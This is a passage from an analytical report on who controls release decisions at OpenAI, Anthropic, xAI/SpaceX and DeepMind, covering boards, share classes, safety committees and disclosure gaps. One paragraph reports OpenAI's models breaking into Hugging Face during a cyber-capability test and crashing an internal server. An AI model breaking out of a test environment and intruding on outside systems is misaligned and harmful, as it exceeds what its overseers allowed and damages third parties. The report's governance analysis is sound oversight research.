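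Ebrahim has a stronger case about what the nonprofit gave up financially. Under the old structure, it would have received everything above the profit caps. Now it has a fixed number of ordinary shares and a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI has not published how many shares that could be. Ebrahim compares the deal with the 1992 conversion of Health Net, a Californian health insurer that regulators required to transfer 80% of its equity to a nonprofit foundation.

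The stake also gives the Foundation a financial reason to avoid delays. Not For Private Gain (2026) values the stake at nearly $200 billion. If a delayed release lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion on paper, twice the minimum it planned in March 2026 to spend in a year. Under the mission-only rule, the company's directors must ignore such losses when they consider safety. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, doubts that directors who serve on both boards can easily ignore the potential profits.

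The Foundation's percentage stake has probably shrunk since 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, its 26% was worth about $130 billion at closing, which implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion. By May 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to the Associated Press (2026). At that valuation, a 26% stake would be worth $222 billion, while a $200 billion stake would be about 23%. The figures are rounded and come from different months, so 23% is a rough estimate. Issuing shares to new investors would explain the fall. This dilution reduces the Foundation's claim on OpenAI's value but doesn't affect its Class N rights, so an outsider who tracks only the percentage will wrongly conclude that the Foundation has lost control.

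The Foundation could also lose control if its board decided to give up the Class N stock. California's attorney general would receive notice of any resulting change of control but would have no automatic right to block it. The Foundation's own directors, most of whom also help run the company, are therefore the people best placed to end nonprofit control.

### Two boards with mostly the same members

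At the recapitalisation the Foundation had eight directors, including Altman, and seven of them also sat on OpenAI Group's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Not For Private Gain points out that both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

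OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid fragmented governance. Critics think it leaves the nonprofit unable to supervise the business. Directors can hardly provide an independent check on decisions they have already made as members of the other board. Orson Aguilar, a leader of a coalition of Californian nonprofits, asked whether the Foundation is "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk" (The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026)).

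The overlap does, however, make decisions easier to predict. Seven people who voted for a release as directors of the company are unlikely to vote against it as directors of the Foundation, so an outsider can mostly ignore the division of authority between the two boards and concentrate on where management and Kolter's committee might disagree.

The attorneys general required OpenAI to have, within a year of the recapitalisation, a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards. The Foundation announced that he would be a Foundation director but only a non-voting observer on the company's board. A reader who relied on Axios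 would have concluded that OpenAI still had not met the condition.

Even with the correct facts, it is not completely clear that OpenAI has met the requirement. Delaware asked for at least two Foundation directors who do not serve on the company's board, and Christiano's appointment brings the number to two. California's version refers to "at least one current NFP director", where NFP means the nonprofit. Christiano counts if "current" means a director at the deadline, but not if it means a director in October 2025, when the parties signed. The first reading fits the purpose better and the attorney general may well accept it, but the public text supports both.

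### How OpenAI decides on a release

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff run automated tests on a model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or ask for deeper tests. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on the protections they plan to use. The group may then recommend release, request more evidence, or find the protections inadequate and suggest alternatives.

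OpenAI's leadership can reject these recommendations and release a model that the group advised against. Under the agreement with California, the Safety and Security Committee can still halt the release, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. The framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, and describes the committee's role only as oversight, so someone who read it but not the agreement would underestimate the committee's power.

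In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best available evidence that somebody outside OpenAI's management can affect its release dates, though Kolter was describing his own committee in a case where OpenAI was a defendant.

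It is hard to estimate from the testimony how likely the committee is to delay a release, because OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long, or how many it reviewed. Two formal delays would be a rate of 10% if the committee reviewed 20 models, or 4% if it reviewed 50. The informal delays would raise either figure by an unknown amount. The committee may also affect releases it never delays, since managers who expect an objection can add protections first.

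The case of GPT-6 Astra shows how little of this process is visible. The model's skill at cyberattacks led OpenAI to pause some internal work in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI confirmed the finding on 1 September and released the model two days later.

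| Stage | What OpenAI or others disclosed about Astra | What outsiders could not observe |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Early results were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level | The Capabilities Report as the advisory group received it |
| Finding on the threshold | OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September | Whether members of the advisory group disagreed, and when they reached their view |
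| Protections | OpenAI listed stricter isolation, monitoring and other measures | The internal Safeguards Report and the group's recommendation |
| Management's decision | OpenAI released Astra on 3 September | Whether Altman or a delegate decided, and whether the decision followed the group's advice |
| Committee review | No account of the committee's part in OpenAI's safety overview | Whether the committee asked for changes or a delay |
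| Government review | OpenAI submitted Astra before release, and officials requested no changes | What the officials tested and what they would have done about a refusal |

OpenAI's announcement of 7 August and the *Safety overview* (2026) that accompanied the release mention neither the advisory group nor the committee. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed Astra for an unspecified time to add protections and ensure a smooth launch. Outsiders therefore know about the delay but not whether it came from the advisory group, Kolter's committee, or Altman acting on his own judgment. Each possibility would imply something different about the next release. The government review adds less uncertainty because it was voluntary and gave officials no formal power of approval (The Next Web, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026).

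The written policy would have misled a forecaster more than the ownership structure would have. For a model at the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified protections that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August it paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new security controls. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI then declared the model Critical without having updated the framework, and improvised the protections. OpenAI could reply that it did specify protections, but in announcements rather than in the framework. Someone who read the policy literally on 7 August would probably have predicted a more complete halt, lasting longer than the 27 days that passed before release, even if they had known exactly who appoints the directors.

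Staff far below either board make some important safety decisions. Before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's security staff had linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' cyber skills. On 27 June they advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the models crashed an internal server, and three days later staff resumed the tests. The Safety and Security Committee has a legal right to halt a test, but it can only act on problems it knows about. OpenAI has assigned the committee to oversee the investigation, but outsiders do not know whether anybody told it about the earlier warnings. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have staff of their own.

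### Which promises can outsiders check?

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 commitments from the restructuring. Its authors work for two advocacy groups and regard the restructuring as a loss for the public, but they classify the commitments cautiously.

| Assessment of OpenAI's compliance | Number of commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
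| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Uncertain | 1 |
| Not yet due | 2 |

The largest group consists of commitments that OpenAI was presumed to be keeping because there was no sign of a breach. Specialist lawyers who had followed the case for more than a year could confirm compliance with only a quarter of the list. They lacked the contract that gives the committee its approval right, the September 2024 board resolution that defines its authority, and the agreement under which the company supplies the Foundation with staff and services. OpenAI also has not published how it interprets "safety and security", so nobody outside knows which decisions the mission-only rule covers. California's attorney general is in a better position than an outside forecaster, because OpenAI must send that office the contract on the committee's powers.

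Outsiders must also distinguish promises that carry legal penalties from those that do not. OpenAI can be fined under California's Senate Bill 53 for breaking its Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026. Not For Private Gain found that several commitments, including the promise to stop development at the Critical level, appear only in the Preparedness Framework, which remains the basis of OpenAI's internal practice. OpenAI faces less legal risk for breaking these commitments, though they are the ones an assessor would most like to rely on.

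Even when someone alleges a breach, the public may not learn the outcome. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the California law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, according to Fortune (2026).

Musk's lawsuit did not settle whether OpenAI had lawfully moved away from its nonprofit origins. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, accused Altman and others of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, PBS reported. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Fortune (2026)). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to DW.

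The trial was more useful as a source of information. It produced Kolter's account of the delays, which OpenAI had not volunteered. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was also asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on safety research. He replied that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". His answer suggests that he thinks of safety mainly as the company's job, but it does not prove that the Foundation neglects its oversight, because the question was about research.

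A stock market listing could bring more regular disclosure. On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US securities regulator but had not decided when to list (Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Outsiders cannot read the confidential draft, but OpenAI would have to publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public. Readers could then check whether the Class N rights and the committee's contract remain in force after the listing, and who besides the Foundation can remove a director.

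## Who controls Anthropic?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Seven of the company's founders control the election of the other three and almost every other shareholder vote. Management makes most release decisions. Outsiders knew only part of this before Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Several had published guesses about the rest, and comparing those guesses with the filing shows how far secrecy had misled them.

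### What outsiders knew before the filing

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it described a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. According to Morley and colleagues, the trust would at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors. As time passed and Anthropic raised money, that number would rise to two and then, within four years, to three, a majority. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who would then choose their own successors.

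The trust also had a right to advance notice of actions that could significantly change the company. loops gives two examples from the charter: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. Anthropic called these rights "protective provisions", a term that usually refers to a veto, but they entitled the trust only to notice.

Stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, a power Anthropic called a "failsafe". The required majority would grow with the trust's power, but Anthropic did not publish the percentages. In 2024 critics argued that the trust might therefore be powerless. Amazon and Google might hold enough votes to reach the threshold, and trustees who knew this might avoid opposing investors even if nobody ever used the failsafe. Critics also complained that Anthropic had not said whether the trust had elected all the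 directors it was entitled to.

*Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, an analysis of the company's charter, found that changing the charter's provisions on the trust required a special stockholder majority and the support of at least 75% of the board. On a five-member board, that means four directors, so once the trust had elected three, at least two of those three would have to support any change. But the trust agreement was still secret and might have contained an easier way to make such changes.

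Leaks revealed some of the founders' plans. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* described a new class of stock with extra votes per share. It also relayed a report that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned only about 2% of the company.

On 7 October 2026, loops combined the charter with public announcements to work out who held each board seat. Common shareholders had elected Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Preferred shareholders, who had funded Anthropic privately, had elected one director. The other four seats belonged to the trust, but one had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The trust's appointees therefore held three of the six occupied seats, and the charter let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust thus lacked the working majority that a reader of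 the 2023 announcement would have expected it to have by then.

Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as opaque and able to block important decisions.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's new structure has five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
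|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders, among others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on a limited list of matters | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Normally none | Same as Class A |

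The founders' majority is more durable than it appeared from the leaks, because Class F's 50.1% of the vote stays fixed however many other shares exist. With ordinary supervoting shares, which might carry ten votes each, founders can lose control by selling shares or as the company issues more stock.

Anthropic's founders win general shareholder votes, including those for three directors, but have no vote on the trust's four directors. Readers can easily confuse the founders' control with the trust's. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, describes the trust as controlling the board. Five days later, Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, wrote that nobody would be able to outvote Amodei and six other people. Each is right about one kind of vote. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warns against adding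 the two powers together as if they were shares of the same vote.

Anthropic's seven founders hold a much larger share of the votes than of the company's stock. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares amount to about 5% of the company. These figures imply that Anthropic has roughly 16.9 billion shares and that the founders own about 10% of them. Because the founders hold at least 50.1% of the votes, their ratio of votes to cash-flow rights is about 5, more than twice the median in the study that linked higher ratios to less accurate forecasts among American companies.

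Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. If all seven do, their combined stake will fall to about 2% and the ratio will rise to about 25. They will keep control, because a founder can give away up to 98% of their shares without losing a say in the Class F vote. But they will have much less money at stake in any release, so their financial incentives will become more like the trustees'. Someone judging by the ratio alone would conclude that the founders' motives were becoming less trustworthy.

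### When the founders disagree or leave

The seven founders own Class F through a company called Founder LLC. Its members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann is not a member, though Anthropic still considers him a cofounder, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026). An outsider who counted votes from a list of Anthropic's cofounders would therefore have included Mann, who has no say over the share.

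If a majority of the remaining founders cannot agree on how to vote, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders support a shareholder proposal, two oppose it and two abstain, so no position has the four founders it needs. If 60% of Class A votes favour the proposal, 60% of the Class F votes, which make up 50.1% of the total, also count in favour, and the proposal passes with 60%. Ordinary shareholders, who usually cannot affect the result, would have decided it.

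Deadlock is also one of the few situations where some of the filing's smaller contracts could matter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei cast the votes of charities that own Anthropic shares. Those votes add little to the founders' power while the founders agree, but could help Amodei against the others if they disagree.

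Class F disappears once the number of founders in Founder LLC has stayed below three for 90 days, so at least five of the seven would have to leave. Because Class T has no expiry date, the trust would then be the only holder of a special right to elect directors. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point.

According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the board would also divide into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms. Only about a third of the seats would normally come up for election each year, which would slow a hostile takeover. An assessment of who controls Anthropic in 2026 could therefore become wrong because founders retire, even if nobody changes the rules.

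### How good were the guesses?

The filing confirmed most of what loops had inferred, although it changed the answer to the question that had worried critics most.

| Inference on 7 October | Verdict | What the filing or later events showed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic would amend its charter again to give founders special votes | Right | Class F gives them 50.1% of the general vote |
| Anthropic might publish the trust agreement during the listing | Right | It filed the agreement with the prospectus |
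| The trust would act through its directors if it disliked a decision | Right | It has no authority over daily management or strategy |
| Trustees choose new trustees, perhaps under unpublished rules | Right on the main point | The trust appointed its newest members itself |
| A large majority of shareholders could dissolve the trust | Partly right | The founders can overrule it with the employees' support |
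| A separate voting agreement might restrict whom the trust appoints | Open | The exhibits include a stockholders' agreement, but none under that name |
| The investors' director probably had powers in an unpublished agreement | Overtaken | The trust and the founders can now elect every director between them |

The Wall Street Journal overstated the power of Anthropic's trust when it described the trust as able to block important decisions. As Popular AI points out, Anthropic's prospectus explicitly denies the trust and its trustees authority over day-to-day management and strategy. The trust can protect some of its own rights. For example, the charter that loops examined required the trust's consent to convert its special stock into ordinary shares. But an outsider who took the Journal's description literally would have expected the trustees to be able to veto a model release directly, which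 in most cases they can't.

Critics in 2024 were right to suspect that somebody could overrule the trust, but probably wrong to worry that it was Amazon or Google. Business partners now hold mostly non-voting shares, and even all the Class A holders together cannot outvote a united group of founders. Cloud and chip contracts could still give these companies leverage outside shareholder votes.

The filing's publication probably changed forecasts of releases less than it changed beliefs about who holds power. Before the filing, an outsider might have thought that investors had a 10% chance of deciding a contested release and, if they did decide, would halt it with probability 0.1. After the filing, the outsider assigns that 10% chance of deciding to the founders instead. If the founders would also halt the release with probability 0.1, the forecast stays the same. It changes only if the founders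 are more or less cautious than investors, which the share classes don't show.

The filing also disclosed some previously hidden information, but in a complex form. The prospectus runs to more than 330 pages before the financial statements, and Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with it. Large parts of the commercial agreements are blacked out.

### Can anyone overrule the trust?

In 2023 Anthropic expected most changes to the trust to have the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. The failsafe was for cases in which the trustees refused. Mowshowitz says that after the listing, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Stokel-Walker says the structure is very difficult to change because doing so needs substantial agreement from several parties.

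Employees vote through Class E stock on matters that Popular AI describes as "specified protections". They lose the stock if they go to work for a rival, so rival developers cannot gain influence over Anthropic by hiring its staff. However, this also means that a worried employee who leaves for a competitor loses their vote.

Anthropic's employees have a formal role in some disputes, unlike the OpenAI staff who forced their board to retreat in 2023. Outsiders can at least see this power in advance, which would have been hard at OpenAI, but they still have to predict how employees would use it. Many employees of a successful startup own shares and would lose money if a long delay reduced the company's value. Some Anthropic employees may also have joined because of its safety mission.

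A change of trustees could matter as much as a change of rules. The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In October 2026 the trust had four members and one vacancy. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who had joined days before the filing. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. If so, outsiders should expect it to react more readily to misconduct or reckless management than to a technical dispute about test results. The trustees' careers are weak evidence of how they would react, because they can take expert advice.

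Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in a planned annual series, ends with a commentary from the trust. Outsiders have little else to judge the trustees by. A yearly statement could show a change in the trustees' concerns, but outsiders probably couldn't use it to predict how the trustees would act on a particular model.

### If the trust wants to stop a release

If management wanted to release a new model in two weeks and the trustees wanted to wait for better safeguards, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would make the decision under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's policy on severe risks. The trust could respond in several ways, and management or the founders could resist at each stage.

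| Stage | What the trust can do | How others can resist |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the model | Receive safety briefings and ask for an outside review of the risk report | Staff prepare the briefings and the report |
| Approving the risk report | Refuse approval if the case relies heavily on risks that rivals already create | Management can rest its case on other arguments |
| Giving advice | Urge management or the directors to wait | Neither has to follow the advice |
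| Board vote | Rely on the four directors it elected | Management needs to persuade only one of them if its own three directors stay united |
| Changing the board | Remove its directors and elect others | The founders can seek the employees' support to overrule it |
| Carrying out the decision | Rely on the new board to instruct or replace the chief executive | Staff can threaten to leave |

The trust has a direct veto only at the second stage, and only for some risk reports. Otherwise it has to work through the board. Its four directors do not have to follow its instructions, and any of them could sincerely conclude that a release serves both shareholders and the public.

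A four-to-three majority is also fragile. If the other three directors vote for release, the trust needs all four of its directors to vote against it. If each has an 80% chance of doing so and they decide independently, all four will vote against release only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The trust would then lose more often than not, even though each of its appointees probably agrees with it. In practice the four would discuss the evidence and influence each other, which would move the probability closer to 80%.

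An empty seat could make an even larger difference. With the vacancy that existed on 7 October, the trust could have done no better than a three-to-three tie, which the charter would have let Amodei break. Unless he had a conflict of interest, there would have been no chance of stopping the release if he and his allies objected. An outsider could have learned more about such a dispute by checking whether the trust had filled its seat than by studying most of the rules for amending the trust.

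Replacing directors would strengthen the trust's position because new directors could instruct management or dismiss the chief executive. But the trustees would have to find candidates, brief them and stay united under pressure. If that took a month, management could release the model before they finished. The new board could still withdraw a model that Anthropic runs on its own or its partners' computers, but customers would already have used it. Withdrawing a popular product is also more expensive than delaying one.

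The founders' 50.1% guarantees them three board seats, provided they agree among themselves, but does not let them outvote the trust on its four directors. It also means that no revolt by ordinary shareholders could help the trustees. The founders include the chief executive and the president, who control information and staff day to day. For much of the dispute, the trustees would therefore have legal power and the founders practical power.

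The trust could also act through the board's safety and risk committee. In October, the committee's two members, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell, both held trust seats. But while OpenAI's safety committee has explicit power to halt a release, Kevin Frazier saw no explicit mandate for Anthropic's management to defer even to the full board. Without such a mandate, a forecaster should assume that the board would have to intervene on its own initiative, probably with little time.

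The trust still has some use, since managers may delay a model to avoid a confrontation with trustees who can replace most of the board. But forecasters who treat the trust's board majority as a veto are likely to overestimate the probability of a halt.

### Protection from investors

Anthropic's main argument for the trust starts from the normal rules of corporate law, under which stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors but the wider public cannot. Customers and suppliers can at least bargain with a company over price and terms, but a person harmed by a dangerous AI system may never have dealt with its developer. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation lets its directors consider such people's interests but does not make directors accountable to them. Anthropic therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", with a duty to consider the public and no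 financial stake of its own.

Class F adds a second layer of protection. If a safety delay lowered the share price and funds holding 80% of Class A demanded new management, they would have about 40% of the general vote, and founders voting together would still defeat them. In this respect the structure makes forecasting easier, because outsiders can largely ignore the risk that activist shareholders will force a release. That risk is real at a company whose shareholders elect the whole board.

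Anthropic's founders would still bear some of the cost of a delay. Before the listing, Reuters reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. If a delay cut that by 1%, the founders' combined 10% stake would lose about $1.5 billion on paper, or about $300 million on the part they have not pledged to give away. Anthropic's governance is roughly meant to give control to people with little to lose from a delay, a description that only partly fits the founders.

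Investors have mostly accepted similar arrangements elsewhere. Lichtenberg cites figures from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one share class. Since 1980, such companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. This suggests founder control need not hurt investors, although successful founders may simply have had the bargaining power to demand extra votes. It does not show that founders make safer decisions.

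The main objection to the trust is that protecting the company from investors also protects its managers from almost everyone else. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the design is a gamble on the character of the five trustees. He added that the founders helped choose the first trustees, which could either preserve the mission or make the trustees less independent. Because of the trust's power over the board, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempt it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, which gave management a more formal role in governance.

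Anthropic also has a fallback in case the trust fails. If someone with no duty to the mission gained control of the Class T stock, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. This relies on the directors' own judgment, as PBC status usually does.

### What outsiders could have forecast about the safety policy

An outsider who knew nothing about Anthropic's share classes could have expected, from what the company wrote in 2023, that its Responsible Scaling Policy would let it defend its decisions by citing the risks its rivals already create. Anthropic wrote that its safety research depended on building frontier models, and that commercial success paid for those models. It also hoped to influence competitors, which it thought required a viable company. A developer with these beliefs has a strong reason to avoid a policy that would make it stop while its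 rivals continued.

The prospectus fits the same forecast. Mowshowitz concludes from it that Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company but will not slow frontier development alone, because it thinks the rest of that effort has to be industry-wide. Whether or not the trust agreement was public, the company's stated strategy was a better guide to this position than any count of votes.

Ownership matters more when Anthropic argues that a competitor's risk justifies taking a similar one, because the trust can reject risk reports that rely heavily on this argument. The trustees have no duty to maximise Anthropic's value and hold no shares in it, so they may be less willing than management to accept the argument. But they could also accept it readily if they believe that a weaker Anthropic would leave the field to less careful companies. Either way, an outsider who sees this argument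 in a risk report should give the trustees' views more weight than usual, because the trustees can then refuse approval without first winning a board vote.

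## What can outsiders see when a developer sits inside a larger company?

Outsiders can usually tell who controls the parent company, but they see much less of how its AI unit makes safety decisions. Elon Musk clearly controls SpaceX, which since February 2026 has owned xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot. But in describing its board and management, SpaceX does not identify who approves new versions of Grok. Google has owned DeepMind since 2014, and for years outsiders did not know who sat on the board meant to oversee DeepMind's most powerful AI.

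### xAI's unannounced change of legal form

xAI registered in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary for-profit company. A month later it became a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC, with the purpose of creating a "material positive impact on society and the environment". It gave up that status in May 2024 without an announcement. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, has pieced together what happened next.

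| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | xAI amends its charter and stops being a benefit corporation |
| November 2024 | xAI sues OpenAI and describes itself in court as a Nevada benefit corporation |
| March 2025 | xAI buys X, Musk's social network |
| May 2025 | xAI claims benefit corporation status in court again |
| August 2025 | LASST, a legal advocacy group, publishes the change |
| February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI |

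Fortune (2025) repeated the mistake in May 2025, a year after the change, when it listed xAI alongside Anthropic as a company that had chosen to be a public benefit corporation. Outsiders went on believing xAI had this status for 15 months after it ended, longer than the roughly 13 months xAI had held it.

Anyone who looked up xAI's records could probably have found the change, because companies normally file charter amendments with the state where they are registered. But few assessors have a reason to recheck a company's legal form every few months. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* explains that under Nevada law, a benefit corporation must have an outsider assess its social impact every year and publish a report. An assessor who asked xAI for its latest report might have learned that it no longer had to produce one.

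The clearest harm would be a safety rating that gave xAI credit for a status it no longer had. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) could have contained this error, because company structure was one of its ten governance indicators and its researchers gathered evidence from mid-May to late November 2024, almost entirely after the change. But xAI received an F for governance, so any credit for its legal form was too small to raise it above the bottom grade. The same error could have mattered more for a company with better marks. The summer 2025 edition, for example, praised Anthropic's PBC structure as a sign of its commitment to good governance. The hidden change misled reporters, but there is no proof that it raised a rating.

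It probably didn't make predictions of xAI's releases much worse either, because benefit corporation status is a weak predictor of them and Musk ran the company under both legal forms. The court statements are more useful as evidence about xAI's reliability. They may have been a lawyer's oversight, but a company that misdescribed its own legal form for months could also be wrong about its safety work, which is much harder to check.

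### What SpaceX's prospectus reveals about Grok

xAI's merger with SpaceX made Musk's control easier to see. As a private company, xAI did not have to publish a prospectus. Before SpaceX could sell shares to the public, it had to describe its governance in detail, which it did in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

SpaceX planned two main classes of stock for its listing. Class A shares, which it offered to the public, carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. Class B holders also elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, or five of the eight. Musk holds a majority of Class B and of the combined vote, so he can choose all eight. Only Class B holders can remove him from the board. The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), which objected to the arrangement, notes that the right to elect 51% of the directors lasts as long as a single Class B share exists.

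SpaceX's directors are in a much weaker position than the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman, because Musk could replace any of them who turned against him.

Musk would have 79% of the votes and 42% of the equity in SpaceX, according to Fortune (2026). His ratio of votes to cash-flow rights would be about 1.9, compared with 3.8 for the OpenAI Foundation and 5 for Anthropic's founders. Yet he has firmer control of his company than either of them, and his ratio is lower only because he also owns a large part of it. An outsider who used the ratio to rank the three developers by concentration of power would therefore put them in the wrong order.

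The prospectus also gives some idea of Musk's incentives. In January 2026 the board granted him a billion restricted Class B shares, which he will receive in full only if SpaceX reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and establishes a colony of at least a million people on Mars. A further 302 million shares depend on the company's market value and on data centres in space. Musk can already vote all these shares, though he has not yet earned any of them. The targets reward growth and computing capacity, which might make him impatient with delays. But they are so distant that holding back one version of Grok for a month would hardly affect his chances of meeting them.

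SpaceX is much less specific about who makes decisions on Grok's safety. Its board oversees the most significant risks, while management is directly responsible for assessing and reducing them. The board planned an audit committee and a pay and nominations committee for the listing, but AI safety is not among the main duties described for either. None of the three executive officers the company names (Musk, president Gwynne Shotwell and finance chief Bret Johnsen) has a title specific to AI.

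Outsiders can reasonably infer that Musk has the final say over Grok whenever he wants it. They will find it harder to tell whether he approves each release himself or leaves most of them to engineers, and whether anyone would tell him about a worrying test result before a launch. Whatever his voting power, Musk might not know if junior staff let a dangerous test continue, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face breach.

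The prospectus is more informative about harms that could cost SpaceX money. In it, SpaceX warns that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode carry a higher risk of explicit, exploitative or misleading output, and describes investigations into claims that people used Grok to make sexual images without consent. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, some of which could come from complaints about such images. SpaceX was therefore still offering these modes while expecting legal trouble over them, which gives forecasters better evidence of its tolerance for risk than anything in its share structure.

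SOC Investment Group objected that SpaceX's IPO filing omitted a March 2026 post in which Musk said xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" after a series of departures, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. The group mainly wanted to know whether SpaceX should have reduced the stated value of xAI's assets. But a safety assessor would also want to know that a developer was replacing many of its senior people, because the new ones may not follow the old procedures.

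Much of what outsiders know about safety work at xAI comes from other sources. The Washington Post found that only "two or three" people at xAI worked on safety in January 2026, according to a letter described by Encode, an AI policy advocacy group. 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that a former engineer, Devin Kim, sued xAI and SpaceX in June, claiming that xAI had fired him for raising concerns about Grok. Kim's claims are untested, and the safety team may have grown since January. But if the staffing figure is roughly right, few people at xAI were in a position to argue for a delay, whoever had the authority to order one.

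xAI has also become less willing to answer questions. It responded to the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2024 but was one of four companies that did not in 2026, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The merger may have had nothing to do with this, since three companies outside SpaceX did not respond either.

### DeepMind's search for independence

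DeepMind's founders tried to secure a say over their most powerful technology before they sold the company to Google in 2014. The two companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. 9to5Google, drawing on reporting by the magazine *1843*, explains that the agreement prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own. If DeepMind created artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, an ethics board would have sole control of it. The board's membership was secret, although all three founders were rumoured to be on it.

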